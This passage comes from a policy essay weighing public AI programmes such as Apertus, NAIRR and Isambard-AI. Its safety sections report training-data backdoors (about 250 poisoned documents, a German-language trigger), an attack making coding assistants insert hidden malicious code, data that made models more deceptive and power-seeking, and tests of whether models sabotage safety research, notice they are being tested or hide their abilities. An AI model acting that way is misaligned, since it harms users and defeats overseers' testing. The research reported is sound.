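Lockwood also doubts that government machines are reliable enough. He challenges government laboratories to train a trillion-parameter model to completion on one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, rather than just run a few steps and publish a paper. And he asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget, since a private company would never let so many expensive chips sit idle.

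Apertus resolves some of these questions. Alps was among the ten fastest supercomputers in the world, and CSCS kept a training run going on it for months until the model was finished. But Apertus has 70 billion parameters, far short of a trillion. The project also found the staff it needed, and its technical report names about a hundred people, mostly from universities and CSCS. Many were academics who could treat the work as research, so the project is little evidence of whether a ministry could recruit a permanent team to run a service for millions of people.

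In some ways the Swiss project resembles what Lockwood would prefer. He criticizes Sitaraman and Pascal for ignoring decades of successful partnerships in which the Department of Energy and NSF pay universities and contractors to run national supercomputers. He also notes that private and public developers already share much of their software, such as PyTorch, a standard tool for training models. During his own time in government, he kept getting paid through a budget lapse because he worked for a contractor. His objections are therefore strongest against a government agency that tries to do everything itself, and weaker against a publicly funded model that universities build. Neither arrangement removes the cost of reaching the frontier.

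### What a weaker model is good for

Supporters of Apertus reply that it does not need to match ChatGPT. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), presents it as a way to train specialists and a base that others can adapt. Few students anywhere get to work on a large modern model. If some who work on Apertus later leave for private companies, Lockwood would count that as a failure to keep staff, but SATW considers training them one of the project's purposes.

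Apertus has also attracted users. The canton of Ticino has decided to use it to translate administrative documents, Ibrahim reports. The main beneficiary is the canton's migration office, which handles sensitive papers in several languages. AI Singapore chose Apertus partly because its researchers could find out exactly what was in the training data. Researchers can also run experiments that need control over training from the start. For example, the Swiss team planted false facts about Pokémon in the data, along with a trigger phrase meant to make the model answer in German, to test whether such tampering survives later training.

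Apertus's overall usage is unclear. The model has passed four million downloads, but its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of only about 70 outside deployments. The project takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing power, which other scientists could have used, and Lavrovsky told Ibrahim that this has caused some debate.

Falling prices strengthen the case for a model below the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that costs $1 million to use today would cost about $6,000 in two years. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents under 18 months later.

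A public service will eventually be able to translate residence permits cheaply, because tasks that need a fixed level of ability cost less as models and methods improve. Private companies make most of these improvements, and a public developer has to adopt them to get the savings. Private services get cheaper too, so price becomes a weaker reason to build a public one. Privacy, language coverage and control over the data are better reasons for Ticino's choice.

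Cheaper access to older abilities does not close the gap with the newest ones. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, has tested Apertus in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* reports that the share of answers meeting one of its quality standards rose from 40% with the first Apertus to 59% with version 1.5. Over the same period, Liip moved its main system to a newer OpenAI model, and that system's share rose from 70% to 87%. The gap shrank only slightly, and the new Apertus still did worse than GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different software around the model and the newer versions had answered only a few hundred questions.

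For a city chatbot, 59% may eventually become 90%, and residents will not care whether a frontier model could have done better. But a government looking for weaknesses in its own networks needs to find them before attackers do. If the attackers have the latest models, a public model that is two years behind will miss weaknesses they can find, however little it costs to run.

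## Would public AI make AI safer or spread power more widely?

Researchers have already used public machines for valuable safety work. Supporters of public AI also expect it to make private companies behave better and to free governments from depending on them. Those claims are harder to defend, because both effects would require public models or machines much closer to the frontier than today's.

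### Safety research on public machines

Independent researchers need computing power to check what AI companies say about their models, and few can afford much of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that the academic share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. The cost of renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can exceed a university team's budget.

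NAIRR fills a small part of this gap. For example, it supports the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which helps researchers study the internal computations that turn a large language model's input into its output. This research, called interpretability, requires access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give the public, so outsiders mostly work on open-weight models.

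A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to test whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into adding hidden malicious code to software while the assistant's answers still looked normal. According to NSF, the team found a risk that ordinary software checks can miss, because the attacker targets the assistant rather than the program it writes.

Britain gives safety researchers a stronger claim on its public computers. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public compute. The £1.5 billion figure covers supercomputing programmes that the Institute shares with many other users, so it does not measure the Institute's share.

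Two of the Institute's projects ran on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. The first, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many malicious documents an attacker must insert into a model's training data to plant a "backdoor", a hidden flaw the attacker can exploit later. About 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, although researchers had assumed that larger models, which train on more text, would require proportionally more.

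For the second project, Geodesic Research worked with the Institute to test whether stories about dangerous AI make models behave worse. The team trained models from scratch on data that included invented news, research articles and fiction about AI. Material that showed AI behaving badly made the models more deceptive and power-seeking, while material that showed it behaving well made them less so. The positive material had a strong effect even when it made up 0.1% of the data.

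These experiments are a good use of public compute because they involve training models repeatedly with small changes to the data, which nobody can do through a company's chatbot. OpenAI has since used Geodesic's datasets in its own experiments, so research on a public machine can inform work at a private lab. But no lab has to act on what public researchers find.

Public compute is much less help in studying a company's finished model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as research assistants. Another AI model played the user and simulated the software tools. The tasks included making a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some versions the tested model was told to work on its own training.

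The team found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but all those the researchers checked were false alarms. They also counted how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned this in 36.3% of cases and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%.

The figure for GPT-5 was zero, but the researchers could not read its full reasoning as they could with Anthropic's models. GPT-5 may have had no suspicions, or the team may have been unable to see them. To settle the question, the team needed more access from OpenAI, not a bigger supercomputer.

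The Institute has to negotiate for that access. As of early 2026, Britain had passed no law requiring companies to submit frontier models for testing, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The paper adds that even compulsory testing would not be enough if models could hide their abilities from the testers. Still, a legal right to test models would do more than extra chips to solve the problem Souly and colleagues had with GPT-5.

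Sitaraman and Pascal want government to go further and build frontier models itself. They argue that private companies invest too little in safety because it is a public good, which benefits everyone no matter who pays for it. They would also prefer public employees to be the first to encounter an extremely dangerous model. Government could keep it in a classified facility, would have less commercial reason to release it early, and has decades of experience with nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens.

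That argument works only if the public project reaches the dangerous abilities first. A government whose best model is two years behind would encounter them after the companies, and probably after the public. To be first, it would have to outspend the companies or take control of one of them. It could instead require them to hand over new models for testing before release, which would be far cheaper.

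### Would companies have to match a public model?

Bruce Schneier's case for public AI is mainly about competition. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, he wrote that a public model would set "a baseline of price, quality, and ethical development practices" for companies to match. The public would also have a say in difficult decisions, such as whether to train on copyrighted work.

This works only if the public model is good enough that customers would consider leaving a private one. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, concede that Apertus does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on benchmarks. They praise its transparency, use of renewable energy and compliance with European rules, but give no example of a company that changed its behaviour because of Apertus.

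The 2023 essay *Build AI by the People, for the People* accepts that public AI might be worse than private AI and improve more slowly, but considers wider access worth these drawbacks. That is a reasonable defence of a public service, but it weakens the argument that public AI would put competitive pressure on companies. A free but mediocre chatbot helps people who cannot afford a better one, but gives companies little reason to worry about losing their paying customers.

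The public service also needs enough computing power to take on those customers, though for a chatbot this is less of an obstacle than it might seem. A model the size of Apertus performs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token, or two for each parameter. If Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips served users at 15% of their peak speed, with demand spread evenly through the day, they could process about 500 billion tokens a day. That is 10,000 tokens each for 50 million people, enough for several conversations.

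Agents would use up that capacity much faster. If each person gave an agent one long task a day that took a million tokens, the same machine could serve only 500,000 people, with no capacity left for research.

Finally, customers have to be able to switch. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can change to another in a minute, but a hospital that has built its software around one company's model would have to retest everything. It might not switch even if the public model were slightly better.

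Ethical standards are the hardest part of the baseline to enforce through competition, because most people choose a chatbot for what it can do. Governments could instead enforce them through their own contracts, for example by buying only from developers that disclose their training data. With Apertus as an example, suppliers could not claim that disclosure is impossible, though they could point to its test scores and argue that openness makes models worse.

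Sitaraman and Pascal make a more modest claim about competition. They argue that even if only the government could use a public model, contractors would have to offer better prices and service because officials could do the work themselves. Sitaraman and Pascal would also regulate the private AI industry like a utility. One rule would make chip, cloud and model companies serve all customers on equal terms. Another could stop a cloud company from also developing models, much as American law once stopped railways from owning the coal they carried.

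Lockwood, the supercomputing engineer who wrote a rebuttal of their paper, thinks they misunderstand the market. He sees AI as one of the most competitive technology races ever, in which companies have little reason to seek a government customer that expects low prices. He also warns that AI companies, unlike water utilities, can move to a country with lighter rules.

If Lockwood is right about how competitive the industry is, a public rival would add little. It could even make AI less safe. Sitaraman and Pascal complain that commercial pressure leads companies to release models without enough testing, and a company losing customers to a public service might test even less.

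### Can a state stop depending on a few companies?

Sitaraman and Pascal's main argument is that the US government endangers national security by relying on a few companies whose interests differ from its own. Their example is Elon Musk, who withheld his company's Starlink satellite service to stop a Ukrainian attack. They also point out that large technology companies do business in China or depend on it for hardware, and that a government with only one supplier has to accept that supplier's prices.

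Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product from the US government over a political disagreement. Starlink is an imperfect example because the customer that went without service was Ukraine. But a government can want a second supplier without ever having been cut off. A more serious problem is that a public AI programme would buy from many of the same companies.

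Two research institutes, AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), wrote to the NAIRR Task Force while it was still planning the programme. They argued that shared infrastructure would subsidise the technology giants that control it and would not democratise access, as FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech* reported. They wanted the launch paused.

Once the pilot was running, AI Now returned to the subject in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), where its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, was sceptical of NAIRR's promise to democratise AI. Sitaraman and Pascal agree that NAIRR depends too much on dominant firms, and propose that government own more of the equipment. Schneier and Sanders similarly wrote in 2023 that the Task Force's $2.6 billion plan would mostly serve Big Tech. By that December, however, Schneier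 thought NAIRR could become the basis of a public option, according to *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation* (2023).

Public compute is too small a subsidy to matter much to these companies. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, and the Bristol team built it with HPE and Nvidia, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The largest cloud companies spend that much in a few hours.

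Dependence is a bigger concern, especially when companies donate the computing, as NAIRR's users found when several of them paused their contributions.

Even the AI Security Institute uses donated computing. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Institute was entitled to use public computers through AIRR, but AIRR projects must take place in the UK. Because the Alignment Project is international, that rule may explain why it needed the credits.

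The fund has since awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are among the fund's backers, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. These companies are helping pay for research into whether people can control AI systems like theirs. The money makes more research possible, but researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to embarrass a funder. The Institute leads the project, and its advisory board includes independent academics, which should limit the problem.

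Countries other than the United States also depend on the American government. Pilz and colleagues note that the United States could block chip sales to foreign projects that threatened its lead in computing. Owning Isambard-AI protects Britain if a cloud company changes its terms, but it would not help Britain replace the machine if the American government refused to let Nvidia export the chips.

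### Could public AI make things worse?

Public compute can also speed up the development of more powerful AI. NSF promotes NAIRR partly as a way to keep the United States competitive in "the global AI race", and Britain gives some of its computing time to AI startups. The effect on the frontier is probably slight for now, because public machines are much smaller than private ones.

A race between governments is a longer-term worry. Kak (2024), in *AI Nationalism(s)*, observed that government AI strategies largely promote national prowess, and called for a focus on public benefit instead. Sitaraman and Pascal want both, and justify public AI partly by the need to compete with China. If the United States built a public frontier model to compete, China would have a reason to spend more too. A few university supercomputers are unlikely to provoke the same response.

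Public AI could also give government too much influence over what people read and believe. Someone has to decide which sources a public model relies on and which values it reflects. Jeremy Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, expects those choices to change with the party in power. In a 2026 Washington Examiner article, *The government has no business in AI*, he suggests that one administration might give more weight to the Wall Street Journal and another to the New York Times. He also predicts that politicians would fight over where to put the data centres and that the model would be obsolete before it was finished.

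Apertus is a modest counterexample to the last prediction, since people were still adopting it a year after its release. The political risk is harder to dismiss, because NSF's cancellation of grants in 2025 showed how quickly a new administration can change what a public research agency supports. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk. They want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI, but a new administration could weaken those too.

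In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues more broadly that state ownership would slow innovation, reward politically connected companies, weaken the United States against its rivals and threaten free speech. He opposes nationalization, government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals, but does not discuss public compute or a public option.

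Some of Thierer's arguments also apply to public AI programs. Officials who choose which startups get time on AIRR are picking winners, which Thierer thinks governments do badly. His warning about free speech applies less well, because he wants people to have many models to choose from and a public option adds one. A public model would threaten that choice if government required people to use it or subsidized it so heavily that private rivals closed.

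Despite their different politics, Thierer and Schneier also both worry that government shareholdings bring companies and the state too close together. Thierer rejects such holdings and prefers broad-based taxes or general regulation. Sanders and Schneier do not rule them out, but think that taxing AI companies' energy use and building a public model would work better. In their June 2026 article, they point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that the money has made Norway slower to act on climate change without making the companies greener.

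### How the effects compare with nationalization

Nationalizing frontier AI labs would let a government delay a training run, order more tests or withhold a finished model. Public compute and public models give it no such power over private labs, so it would still need regulation or export controls to restrain them.

A government that owned the AI labs would not necessarily use that power to make AI safer. According to the R Street Institute, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. This shows that even limited ownership rights can change what a company does. If the government owned the leading AI lab, a president might delay a dangerous model, or might release it early to help the economy before an election.

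Public AI would concentrate power less than nationalizing the labs. A public model adds another developer, even if a weak one, and public compute lets more people do research. Taking over every leading American lab would put their models under the government, which also commands the army and the police. Thierer quotes the free-speech campaigner Greg Lukianoff, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". Seizing one lab and leaving its rivals private would be less extreme, but the government would then be regulating its own competitors.

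Supporters of public control can reply that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Sitaraman and Pascal use this reasoning to argue that public employees should handle the most dangerous models, since Congress and the press could hold those employees accountable. But they also want those models in classified facilities, where reporters could not go and most members of Congress would see little of the work.
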